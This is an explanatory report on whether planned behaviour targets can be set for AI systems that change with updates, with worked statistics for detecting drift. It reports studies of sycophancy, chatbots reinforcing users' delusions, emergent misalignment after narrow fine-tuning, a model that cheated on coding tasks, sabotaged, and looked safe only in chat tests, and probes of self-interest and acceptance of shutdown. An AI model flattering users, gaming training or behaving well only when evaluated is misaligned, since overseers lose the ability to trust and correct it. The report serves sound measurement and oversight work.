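# Can a fixed expected behavioural trajectory be specified for a learning system whose behaviour changes with each model update?

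## What is an expected behavioural trajectory?

An expected behavioural trajectory is a plan for how an AI system should behave over its successive versions. Its author, who may be the developer, an outside evaluator or a regulator, chooses behaviours that tests can measure, sets figures for each coming version, and later compares them with the test results. But developers keep changing AI systems after release, and some systems also adapt through use. Any such change can alter the system's behaviour, make the tests unreliable, or leave the planned figures of little use.

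Suppose a company runs an AI support assistant for its customers. Some people ask the assistant for account data they have no right to see, and the company wants it to refuse. The company plans for the assistant to refuse 95% of these requests in version 1, 97% in version 2 and 98% in version 3. Version 2 then refuses 93%, and the company has to work out whether something went wrong and, if so, what.

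### Where the behaviour comes from

The assistant runs on a general-purpose language model, a network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, are not set by hand. A training algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides this process into stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model through fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones. Developers usually instil habits such as refusing improper requests during post-training.

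A model is only one part of a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters, web access and other software. When one company builds a customer service chatbot on another company's model, either company can change how the chatbot behaves. Developers often keep fine-tuning a model after release, or connect it to databases of recent facts, because either is far cheaper than repeating pre-training.

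Because the behaviour comes from training, a developer cannot read the code to check whether an update changed when the system refuses requests, and has to run tests instead. This is why people want to write down beforehand what the tests should show.

### Capability, propensity and profile

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. The support assistant may be able to open any account in the database but tend not to read its details out to a stranger.

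The difference matters to anyone setting a target, because more capability is always at least as good for the task in hand, while a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give this a mathematical form. For capabilities they use a standard formula from the theory of examinations. The chance that a system succeeds at a task is

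σ(a(θ − d)),

where θ is the system's ability, d is the difficulty of the task, a fixes how sharply success rises around that difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. At θ = d the chance is one half, and it only goes up from there. For a propensity, each task has a band of suitable levels with a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the chance of success is

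A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency. One factor drops when the tendency is too weak and the other when it is too strong. A scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the band. If u goes to infinity, so that the tendency can never be too strong, the formula reduces to the one for capabilities.

Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average, these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system takes the 1% chance of $500 and a very cautious one takes the certain $10, so only a moderately risk-averse system makes the best choice, the 50% chance of $30.

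The same applies to refusal, because an assistant that refuses everybody scores 100% on improper requests but is useless. A target of refusing 98% of improper requests therefore needs a limit on how often the assistant refuses people who are entitled to their data. The suitable range also depends on the task rather than the system, so the right refusal rate can change when the task changes.

Measured tendencies can help predict a model's behaviour. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues steered models from six families towards either extreme of a propensity, and the propensities they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Combining propensities with capabilities gave better predictions than using either alone. The gain depends on the task. A tendency to answer without the necessary knowledge matters a lot when half the questions have no answer in the supplied text, and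 hardly at all elsewhere. The instruments are still rough. Romero and colleagues have since released test items for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to Machiavellianism, each on a scale from −3 to +3. An AI rater that judged the items without seeing their labels recovered the exact intended range for only 30.5% of them, though it came within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

A system's behavioural profile is its measured capabilities and propensities at one moment. The term comes from *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), in which Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues compare it to the way psychologists describe a person by a few lasting traits instead of a full life history. They exclude from the profile what the system happens to know, such as one customer's billing record, and what its tools and permissions let it do, although both affect how it behaves in a given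 case.

Write b(k) for the profile after update k, and b*(k) for the profile that the plan sets for that point. The expected trajectory is the sequence b*(1), b*(2), b*(3) and so on. The deviation on any one measure i is

b_i(k) − b*_i(k),

which for the assistant's refusals at version 2 comes to 93 − 97 = −4 percentage points. It makes sense to keep a separate deviation for each measure, because a gain in speed or politeness does nothing for the customer whose data has leaked. And since testers only ever see a sample of the system's answers, the 93 is an estimate of b(2) and not the thing itself.

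### Three senses of "expected"

In plans for AI systems, "expected" behaviour can mean what a system should do or what it will probably do. Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, separates prescriptions, which people set for a particular context, from descriptive models, which represent normal behaviour based on data. An assistant that has refused 93% of improper requests every month for a year is behaving normally but may still fall short of what is prescribed.

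The planned 97% could be a target, meaning what the refusal rate should be. It could be a forecast, meaning what the company thinks the rate will be. Or it could be a fixed reference point for describing later measurements, with no claim that 97% is right or likely.

All three appear in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code through which developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to describing how they intend a model to operate, including the principles it should follow and the topics it should refuse. This description is a target, although Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, points out that developers also use such descriptions as a baseline for spotting problematic deviations. For the forecasts,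 developers estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached, and describe in general terms how future versions may differ in capabilities and propensities. The reference is a "safe reference model", roughly a model whose risks the developer knows well and has found acceptable. A new model that resembles it closely enough, and scores no higher on the relevant capability benchmarks, can qualify for lighter duties.

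The code does not combine these pieces into a series of planned scores for successive versions. The forecasts come closest, but there the signatories expressly treat information about future developments as subject to change.

A plan can fail in one of these roles and still work in another. Suppose the company's engineers conclude that version 3 will reach 96% at best. The 98% figure then fails as a forecast, but it may still be a sound target. The company can treat the gap as a measure of the work left, or as a reason to keep version 3 away from account data for now. The company might instead decide that 98% was never worth the inconvenience to honest customers and drop it as a target, but still measure from it so that its figures stay comparable from year to year.

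The choice of reference alone can change the verdict on an update. Suppose version 1 scored its planned 95% and version 2 scored 93% against a planned 97%. Version 2 is then two points below its predecessor and four points below the plan. If version 3 scores 94%, it is better than version 2 but worse than version 1. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updates to the software that plans a self-driving car's movements, can compare an updated planner with several references, including the one originally deployed, the one just before the update and the best so far. Changing only the reference turned some passes into failures or the reverse.

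### Four ways in which a system changes

Onnes defines a learning system as one whose output for the same input could change over time, because someone has updated or retrained the model or because some other process has altered it. The definition needs a slight amendment for language models, which choose their words partly at random and so can answer the same question differently even when the model hasn't changed. A language model counts as a learning system only if its whole spread of likely answers could change.

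The most visible kind of change is an announced release. The developer names or numbers the new version and can test it before anyone uses it. In the plan, k increases by one.

Other changes happen without a change of name. In a case Chan cites, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, a model then in use in ChatGPT, after observing sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) that conflicted with the behaviour it intended. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so if k counted versions by name, b(k) would have changed twice while k stayed the same. An update need not change the weights either. Under the European Commission's code, variants with different tools or safeguards count as versions of one model, and a developer may have to revise its risk report after giving a model extra tools or more computing power at the time of use. An update therefore has to mean any change to a deployed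 system that can alter its outputs, whatever the product is called.

Fine-tuning by a customer is a third way a model's behaviour can change. The support company might train the model further on its own old conversations. The developer's profile would still describe the model it sold, but the company would be running a different one. If a hundred customers did this, the planned trajectory would split into a hundred branches that the developer may never test.

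*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists the combined effect of updates as an open problem. Safety properties that hold for each update separately may not hold when the updates are combined, especially if memories, weights, tools and permissions change together.

The remaining route is continual learning, in which the system learns from its own experience after deployment. In its narrower sense, the term means that the weights keep changing. Training a network on new tasks tends to damage its skill at old ones, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives this as the reason current language models are largely static. The paper also warns that a safe model that learned this way could drift into unsafe behaviour if malicious users fed it bad data or if it accidentally unlearned its safety training.

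Pacchiardi and colleagues use the term more broadly and distinguish three levels. In-context learning lasts only for a single session, as when an assistant's answer to the tenth message depends on the nine before it. Storage-based learning adds a persistent external store, such as a memory of earlier conversations or a file of notes on past cases, while the weights stay fixed. Both are already in wide use. Parameter-based learning, which is still mainly a research subject, changes the system's weights or other parameters in response to what it encounters in deployment.

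They describe a system by an internal state z and draw its answer to an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z, x). In a frozen system z never changes, so every user gets the same distribution for a given input every day. In a continual learner z changes with each exchange, so the profile needs one counter for the session and another for the turn within it, and copies of the same release diverge as they interact with different users.

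Their argument is about systems of this last kind. They exclude new version releases and one-off fine-tuning by users because neither involves continuous and autonomous adaptation. This limits how far their argument applies elsewhere. The obstacles to forecasting they describe, by analogy with chaotic systems, arise when a system keeps changing between tests. Re-testing after every step is infeasible when each user's copy adapts separately. A company can still test version 2 before shipping it. However, if the assistant also has a memory, the 93% figure applies on the day of release but may not a month later.

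### What could explain the 93%?

The obvious reading is that version 2 behaves worse. Perhaps the developer trained it to be more helpful, which made it comply more often with all kinds of requests, including improper ones. If so, the company should fix it or go back to version 1.

Chance could also produce the gap between 97% and 93%. On a test of 100 improper requests, that gap is four answers, and a second run of the same test might well give a different result. Repeated runs and a longer test would help to show whether chance explains the difference.

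Or the test may have changed. The company might have written more devious requests for version 2, or replaced its AI judge, the model that grades the assistant's answers, with a newer one that counts a half-hearted refusal as a failure. Version 1 might have scored only 90% on the new test, which would make version 2 an improvement. Running both versions on the same requests with the same judge separates changes in the assistant from changes in the test. This is harder when the judge can't be kept the same, and *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* treats reliable safety evaluation as unresolved where the system and its evaluator evolve together.

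Finally, the target may no longer fit. Suppose version 1 couldn't check who was asking, so the company classed every request for a full account statement as improper. Version 2 can confirm a customer's identity by sending a code to their phone. It now correctly gives statements to verified customers, but the unchanged test marks each of those answers as a failure. In the terms of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, the suitable band for refusing has moved, and pushing the refusal rate back up to 97% would make the assistant worse at its job.

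More than one of these can be true at once. A developer that has missed its target has an incentive to say the target was wrong, so that claim needs evidence beyond the disappointing score. Version 2 answered seven in every hundred requests, and a reviewer could check the claim directly by counting how many of the answered requests came from customers who had passed the identity check.

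## How much does behaviour change when a model is updated?

The support assistant missed its planned refusal rate by four percentage points. Some real systems have changed by much more than that within a few weeks, in one case under the same model name, while others have hardly changed.

### Two dates, one name

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how chatbots treat people who are sliding into delusions or conspiracy theories. The study used 14 opening messages, such as one from a user who believes that lifts and hallway lights respond to their thoughts. A second language model then played the user, a trusting, easily led person, for 20 turns. Graders marked each reply for four bad behaviours (flattery, raising the emotional stakes, reinforcing a delusion and giving harmful advice) and four good ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They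 rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

In early October 2025 they ran these conversations through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. They compared the results with mid-August results from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, which used the same opening messages. GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, but in October the good outweighed the bad by a similar factor. GPT-4o's results were about the same in both months, so a difference in test procedure probably doesn't explain the reversal.

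The requests to GPT-5 used the model name gpt-5-chat-latest. According to OpenAI's documentation, this name points to the GPT-5 snapshot that ChatGPT currently uses. A company that built its assistant on gpt-5-chat-latest in August could have been running a very different model by October without changing its own code.

The direction of the change is more certain than its size. The comparison rests on 14 conversations per model at each date, and GPT-5 itself did the grading. Two human graders also scored the October conversations and favoured good behaviour over bad by 5.05 to 1.95 per turn. Kirgis and colleagues' own GPT-4o results were stable, so they go too far in concluding that safety testing is "practically for naught" because the system available the next day may differ from the one tested.

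In the ordinary chat window, where most people use the models, bad behaviour fell from 7.40 per turn in GPT-4o to 2.26 in GPT-5. Emotional escalation dropped to about a sixth of its former level, while flattery only halved. Suggestions to seek help were almost equally common in both models (0.81 and 0.85), but GPT-4o made most of them early, peaking at the fourth turn, while GPT-5 made more as the conversation went on. A target for the average rate would not capture this difference, which could matter a great deal to someone in serious trouble by turn 18.

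GPT-4o's bad behaviour also varied with how the model was accessed, at 12.70 per turn through the API and 7.40 in the chat window. If a plan's August figure came from one and its October figure from the other, the difference could be mistaken for the effect of an update, even if there had been none.

### Earlier and broader comparisons

Chen, Zaharia and Zou used much the same design in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2024) to compare the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and reported large changes on several tasks. According to Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), they also put the same questions to the same version twice, and the answers disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. These rates give some idea of how much answers differ when the model hasn't changed. Both models are long out of date, so the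 study is now mainly of historical interest.

Outsiders can't always tell which version of a commercial chatbot is answering, but if a model's weights are downloadable, anyone can keep a copy of each release and test them side by side. *The Moving Target* audits three successive generations of such models from each of four families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). It applies five trust-related benchmarks with three prompt templates each, for a total of 180 evaluations and 36,000 individual decisions. The average change in scores from one generation to the next was well above what chance alone would produce, even when any one benchmark or family was left out. The average counts rises and falls alike, so it is evidence that trust scores go out of date, but it doesn't show whether newer models are more or less trustworthy.

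The findings on moral values are more mixed. Naser (2026), whose study Kaplan cites, traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. However, *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) presented short moral scenarios to models on six platforms and found mostly stable profiles. Both findings can be right, because a model's broad moral outlook might hold steady while a version is in service and still shift when the developer trains the next one.

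### Changes that nobody asked for

Model updates often change behaviour that developers did not set out to change, so a plan that lists only the intended changes may be incomplete.

In the best-known case, an April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, which OpenAI had not intended. Many users said the model flattered them so much that it was unusable. OpenAI withdrew the update after a week and promised to realign the model's behaviour.

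When GPT-5 launched that August, users made the opposite complaint. OpenAI's demonstrations had stressed software engineering and fewer false statements, as Kirgis and colleagues recount, but many users mainly noticed that the new model was colder than GPT-4o. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, and in October he announced a coming version with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. Within six months, OpenAI had pulled back from flattery, released a colder model and promised a warmer one, so a straight-line forecast of warmth made in April would have been wrong at least twice.

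Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models only on examples of insecure code. The models then gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, for instance that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The same code had little effect when the training examples presented it as serving an educational purpose, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

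The effect is often small, and it varies from model to model. Kaplan reports that Dickson trained nine open models on insecure code and got misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% without that training. Asking for answers in a structured data format doubled the rate. Models from the Qwen 2.5 family largely resisted the insecure code, but Nghiem and colleagues found that training one of them on bad medical advice misaligned it. A model that resists one kind of training may therefore still be vulnerable to another.

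The support company's plan to fine-tune its model on old customer conversations could weaken the model's safety training, since Qi and colleagues showed that even entirely benign data can do this. Further safety training may fix only some of the problems an update causes. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training and then began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, the model looked well behaved in chat tests but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks by itself as an agent.

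Kaplan ran a more controlled version of such experiments on two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. He fine-tuned both on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. Harmful advice made the models more inclined to seek resources or influence for themselves and to comply with harmful requests. Correct advice had a far smaller effect. In a preliminary run that measured seven kinds of behaviour, two changed clearly but the overall score did not, so a company tracking only that score would have missed both changes.

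Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, and this hid the effect of training it on harmful advice. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when 75% of the training advice was harmful. A difference appeared only at 90%. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. An update can therefore change a model's inclinations without changing its results on tests run with reasoning on, and the change can appear later if reasoning is reduced, for example to save money.

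### Counting what gets worse

An average can also hide which cases an update has made worse. *ContinualDrive*, the benchmark for self-driving software, counts them. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each of two trained driving planners on seven groups of real driving scenarios, one group after another. They then ran the original and final versions of each planner through the same 56 simulated scenarios, each 20 seconds long. To pass, the car had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable surface, keep to the right direction and make enough progress.

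The table gives results from the main runs for three of the four update methods. The first retrains all the weights, while the second keeps them fixed and trains small added modules. The third also trains small modules but mixes in stored examples from the earlier groups, which is called replay.

| Planner | Update method | Passed before | Newly failed | Newly passed | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
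| PlanTF | All weights | 32 | 19 | 4 | 17 |
| PlanTF | Small modules | 32 | 12 | 4 | 24 |
| PlanTF | Small modules with replay | 32 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Diffusion Planner | All weights | 48 | 14 | 3 | 37 |
| Diffusion Planner | Small modules | 48 | 28 | 2 | 22 |
| Diffusion Planner | Small modules with replay | 48 | 1 | 2 | 49 |

PlanTF with replay had a net loss of only four passes, but it failed nine scenarios it had previously passed. Similarly, the support assistant's refusal rate could barely change even if the assistant started answering a kind of improper request it used to refuse.

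The order of training made a large difference. Diffusion Planner began with a driving score of 0.823 out of 1. After updates to its small modules on seven groups of data, it scored 0.318 with the groups in one order and 0.776 with the order reversed. The data were the same in both cases, so knowing which data go into an update is not enough to predict how well the model will drive afterwards.

The results also depended on the measure. One common test compares the path a planner proposes with the path recorded in the original driving data. PlanTF improved on this test in 6 of its 12 runs, but it got worse in all 12 in the simulations, where the car's earlier decisions affect the situations it faces later.

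In simulated driving, none of the four methods measurably improved on the original planner in any of the 24 main runs. On a larger set of 720 scenarios, all eight final planners that Li and colleagues tested scored below their starting points. These figures probably overstate how much updates worsen driving on the road. Li and colleagues created the stream of updates by regrouping old driving logs, and training a network on one kind of scenario at a time tends to worsen its performance. Training on all the groups together recovered much of the loss, though it still did not beat the original planner. A manufacturer that tested its updates would also presumably not release the worst ones.

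### When the version is supposed to be fixed

A company might try to avoid these changes in behaviour by staying with one model version, and providers offer fixed model names for this purpose. Anthropic says it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. The software around the model can still change, including the filters for unsafe requests and the rules for selecting words. Anthropic describes the resulting differences as minor.

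In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) found a larger change. The study put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models in many wordings. Part of it compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, under the same name, through the same channel and with matched questions. When asked for a low level of reasoning, the model reasoned on 59% of runs in June and on none in August.

Other changes appeared with reasoning switched off. The model's tendency to choose an option because of its position in a list roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091 on a scale from −1 to 1. These figures come from only 11 matched groups of questions, but two larger comparisons showed a similar fall. The model's tendency to give inconsistent answers to "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" stayed at −0.273. The model also refused to answer two dilemmas about veterinary care that it had previously answered.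 Huang could not tell which part of the surrounding software had changed and found no notice from the provider.

Kaplan's experiments make the loss of reasoning worrying. If reasoning had been masking a drift in Sonnet 4.6's inclinations, the August change would have exposed every customer on the low setting to that drift, even though they had changed nothing themselves. There is no evidence that this happened, but a test run in June could not have ruled it out for August unless it had also covered the model with reasoning off.

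Huang also sent identical prompts, days or weeks apart, to three other fixed versions and found little overall change. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two. GPT-5.6 Luna's individual answers were less repeatable, matching only 85.6% of the time, but its average position on the dilemmas scarcely changed.

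Memory can also change a system's behaviour while its weights stay the same. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 386 conversations between 110 people and GPT-4.1, held weekly for four weeks, in which the system kept a memory of earlier sessions. Over time, it asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions. When the distress came from within, such as from low self-worth, it increasingly set boundaries or referred people elsewhere instead of challenging what they said. The analysis controls for the kind of message the user had just sent, but it can't fully separate the effect of memory from changes in how people talk to a chatbot as they get to know it.

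### A month without detectable decline

Users often complain that a new model is brilliant at launch and gets worse within weeks. NinjaHawk (2026) publicly tested this on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*. The project started with 2,336 questions, mostly in science and mathematics. About 97% of them were questions the model always got right or always got wrong, which are of little use for detecting a small change. The project asked the remaining 78, which the model sometimes got right, every day starting two and a half days after launch.

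The model answered 58.4% correctly in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. Neither later figure met the project's preset threshold for a change.

This is good evidence against a large and lasting fall in accuracy, but not against a smaller one, because the test could reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 percentage points or more. In a trial run, it could not distinguish Opus 5.5 from its predecessor, Opus 5, by accuracy. Output length was a clearer sign of reduced reasoning. When NinjaHawk set the reasoning effort to low, accuracy fell by about 8 points, with a wide margin of error, while the model produced 62% less text. In the daily measurements, the amount of text stayed nearly constant, so the provider probably had not cut the model's reasoning in the way Huang observed at Sonnet 4.6's low setting.

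The questions had right answers and tested what the model could do. They did not test for flattery, refusals or behaviour in long conversations, where Kirgis and colleagues found their reversal. Opus 5.5 might have changed in any of these respects without its score changing.

### Which behaviours move most?

In these studies, what changed most was how a system treats the person it is talking to and how much it reasons before answering. Refusals can also change abruptly, as they did on the veterinary dilemmas. Accuracy on academic questions was steady for a month in Opus 5.5, and average positions on moral dilemmas were steady in the three models that Huang tested twice. This pattern makes sense because developers adjust tone and refusals on purpose, often in response to complaints, and can change the amount of reasoning without retraining anything. The refusal rate that the support company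 wants to plan is therefore one of the less stable behaviours.

This ranking is tentative because the studies use different scales and intervals, and because researchers tend to study behaviours that users have already complained about. Stable behaviour within one version is also little evidence that the next version will behave the same way, since Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes in performance on ordinary tasks between versions three months apart.

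The evidence has gaps that matter for specifying a trajectory. Kaplan's fine-tuning experiments used small models and deliberately bad data. The studies by Kirgis and colleagues, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, and by Huang each compare a commercial model at only two dates, too few to show a trajectory. NinjaHawk has daily measurements, but only for one model, and no update was announced during the series. None of this work used a representative sample of updates, so there is no typical figure for how many percentage points a refusal rate changes with each one. The support company would have to measure that itself by running the same requests on every version it deploys and keeping the results.

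## How can a real change be told from noise?

Suppose the support company gives the same 1,000 improper requests to both versions of its assistant. Version 1 refuses 950 and version 2 refuses 930. The update may have caused the drop, but a second run of version 1 might also have produced a different number. Before the company can interpret a drop of two percentage points, it has to measure how much the refusal rate varies between runs of the same version.

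### Sampling, scoring and the null test

A setting called temperature controls how random a language model's choice of words is. Even at temperature zero, which should in theory remove the randomness, answers vary. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two small models 20 or 30 times each. At temperature zero, the number of different answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, it was 99% for both. Many of these answers probably differed only in wording, which wouldn't affect a count of refusals. But a model may refuse a borderline request on one run and give out the account data on the next.

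Each answer then needs a label, such as "refused" or "answered". When there are thousands of answers, an AI judge usually assigns the labels, and it makes mistakes. Its inconsistency between runs tends to be a minor problem. When Kaplan had his judge label the same 600 answers twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise in his comparisons, and most of the rest came from the randomness of the models he was testing. More test questions would therefore have improved his precision much more than a better judge.

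A null test measures all this noise together by comparing a model with itself. The company runs version 1 twice on the same requests and scores both runs. The true difference is zero, so any gap between the scores is noise. Kaplan did this for 40 model configurations. On one set of questions, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, a range that should miss the true value 5% of the time, excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

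A null test measures noise only under the conditions in which it was run. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's score could differ by up to about 3 points between servers, a difference that two runs on the same server would never show. If the company tested version 1 in March and version 2 in June, it should run version 1 again in June.

### Comparing the same requests

The crudest analysis treats the 950 and the 930 as separate samples, as if each version had received its own 1,000 requests. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the difference, is then

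√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000 + 0.93 × 0.07 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0106,

or 1.06 percentage points. The drop of 2 points is about 1.9 standard errors. By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant above 1.96 standard errors, which chance alone exceeds 5% of the time. The drop just misses.

However, both versions answered the same requests, so the company can check what happened to each one. Suppose version 2 answered 30 requests that version 1 had refused, and refused 10 that version 1 had answered. The other 960 had the same outcome both times and can't show which version refuses more. If the two versions behaved alike, each of the 40 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The difference between losses and gains would then have a standard error of √40, or about 6.3. The actual difference is 20, and

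(30 − 10) / √(30 + 10) ≈ 3.2.

Chance would produce such an uneven split only about 0.2% of the time. Statisticians call this McNemar's test.

Pairing helps because the two versions agree on most requests. The first calculation in effect assumes that version 2 is equally likely to refuse a request whether or not version 1 refused it. If that were true, about 113 requests would have changed outcome, and the paired formula would also give 1.9. Only 40 changed in the example, so there is much less noise for the same net loss of 20.

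### Counting changed outcomes

The share of requests that change outcome is a useful measure in itself. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define it as

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

where x is a request drawn at random from those the system receives, and g_t(x) is the outcome that version t chooses, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. In the example, D is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%.

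This drift statistic, D, can be large even when the refusal rate doesn't change, because lost and gained refusals add up in D but cancel in the rate. If an update loses L refusals and gains G out of n requests, D is (L + G)/n, while the refusal rate changes by (G − L)/n. If the assistant now answers 45 requests it used to refuse and refuses 45 it used to answer, the refusal rate is still 95%, but D is 9%. If the 45 new answers all went to people claiming to be the customer's spouse, the company has a serious new problem that the refusal rate doesn't show.

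The company needs a null test to interpret D, because even an unchanged model gives different outcomes from one run to the next. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found self-disagreement of up to 7%, so a D of 4% could be noise. In the worked example, the uneven 30–10 split is the evidence that the update changed the model's behaviour. If 45 requests had changed in each direction, McNemar's test would not detect a change, but the D of 9% would still be good evidence of one if two runs of version 1 differed on only 3% of requests.

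Abbas and colleagues point out that a changed outcome isn't necessarily a failure, since an update may correct old mistakes. D picks out the requests that someone should read. D also misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. For example, the assistant could refuse the same requests as before but start confirming in those refusals that the account exists.

Averaging over several behaviours hid changes in Kaplan's preliminary run. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored models from 1 to 10 on each of nine aspects of emotional support, and averaging hid changes there too. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44, while the average of all nine fell by only 0.32.

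### Why paraphrases don't count separately

Rewording each question several times makes a test larger but probably not much more informative. If a model reads out a billing address to a caller who claims to be the customer's assistant, it will probably do so however the caller phrases the request, so six wordings give little more information than one.

With m wordings per question and an average correlation ρ between their answers, the variance of the result is larger than for independent questions by a factor of

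1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Kaplan used six wordings and found that this factor reached 3 in some comparisons, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.4. The standard error grows by the square root of the factor. If the company's 1,000 requests were really about 170 questions in six wordings each, and the factor were 3, its result of 3.2 standard errors would shrink to 1.8 and no longer be significant.

Kaplan deals with this by resampling whole questions. A program draws questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and includes every wording of each question. It then recalculates the difference between the models. It repeats the draw and the calculation 10,000 times and uses the spread of the results as the confidence interval.

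The same problem affects published work on emergent misalignment. Reported rates are often below 1%, and Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. The original evaluation by Betley and colleagues used only eight questions, and collecting more replies to them does not increase the number of independent questions.

### What could the test have missed?

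"No significant change" can mean that nothing happened or that the test was too small to detect a change. Kaplan therefore states the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. This is about 1.8 points for the company's paired comparison, which has a standard error of 0.63 points, and about 3 points for the unpaired analysis of the same answers. Halving either figure would take four times as many independent requests.

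A null result is much more useful when reported with the size of change the test could have missed. Suppose version 3 stops refusing 18 prompts that version 2 refused and starts refusing 22 others. The refusal rate rises by 0.4 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.6 to +1.4. The company can then say that any change is probably smaller than 1.4 points in either direction. If it cares only about a drop in refusals, it can use a one-sided version of this analysis, called a non-inferiority test.

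A real change may still be too small to matter. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, count a change as a behavioural shift only if it exceeds a threshold chosen for the measure and its use. In their example, three versions of a medical assistant tell users in an emergency to seek immediate help 85%, 90% and 20% of the time. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, only the second update, from 90% to 20%, counts. A company that cares about a 2-point fall in refusals needs a test that can detect one. The 35 HarmBench questions that Kaplan used for harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points.

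Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run independently every month for a year on an unchanged system, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance can be higher still when the test is repeated after every new observation, which is common practice. Yitao Li simulated this in *Who Drifted* (2026), using a 5% test on recent scores, and got a false alarm in 75% of the series in which nothing had changed.

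Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the average has moved. The monitor starts with a stake of 1, and each new measurement g multiplies it by

1 + λ(q − g),

where q is the baseline average and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before g is known. This version bets on a fall, and a second one with the sign reversed bets on a rise. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the stake has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring goes on. The company can check every day and raise an alarm only when the stake gets that high.

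### Drift of known strength

Kaplan tested his methods on the models he had fine-tuned on medical advice. He trained Qwen3.5-9B with eleven different shares of harmful answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, with four. Every training set used the same 6,000 questions, and the amount of training stayed the same, so only the share of harmful answers varied.

He compared each result with that of the same model trained only on correct advice, because correct advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points relative to the original model. Without this comparison, he might have blamed the harmful advice for the drop.

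One set of probes measured self-interest by testing whether a model declines resources, access or independence that its task doesn't require. Another tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these sets had 180 probes, made up of 30 questions in six wordings. A third set used the HarmBench questions. On self-interest, the smallest shift the test could detect was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and about 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. Qwen with reasoning on gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, which left little room for its answers to vary.

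The table shows the change in the share of desired answers on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with training on correct advice only.

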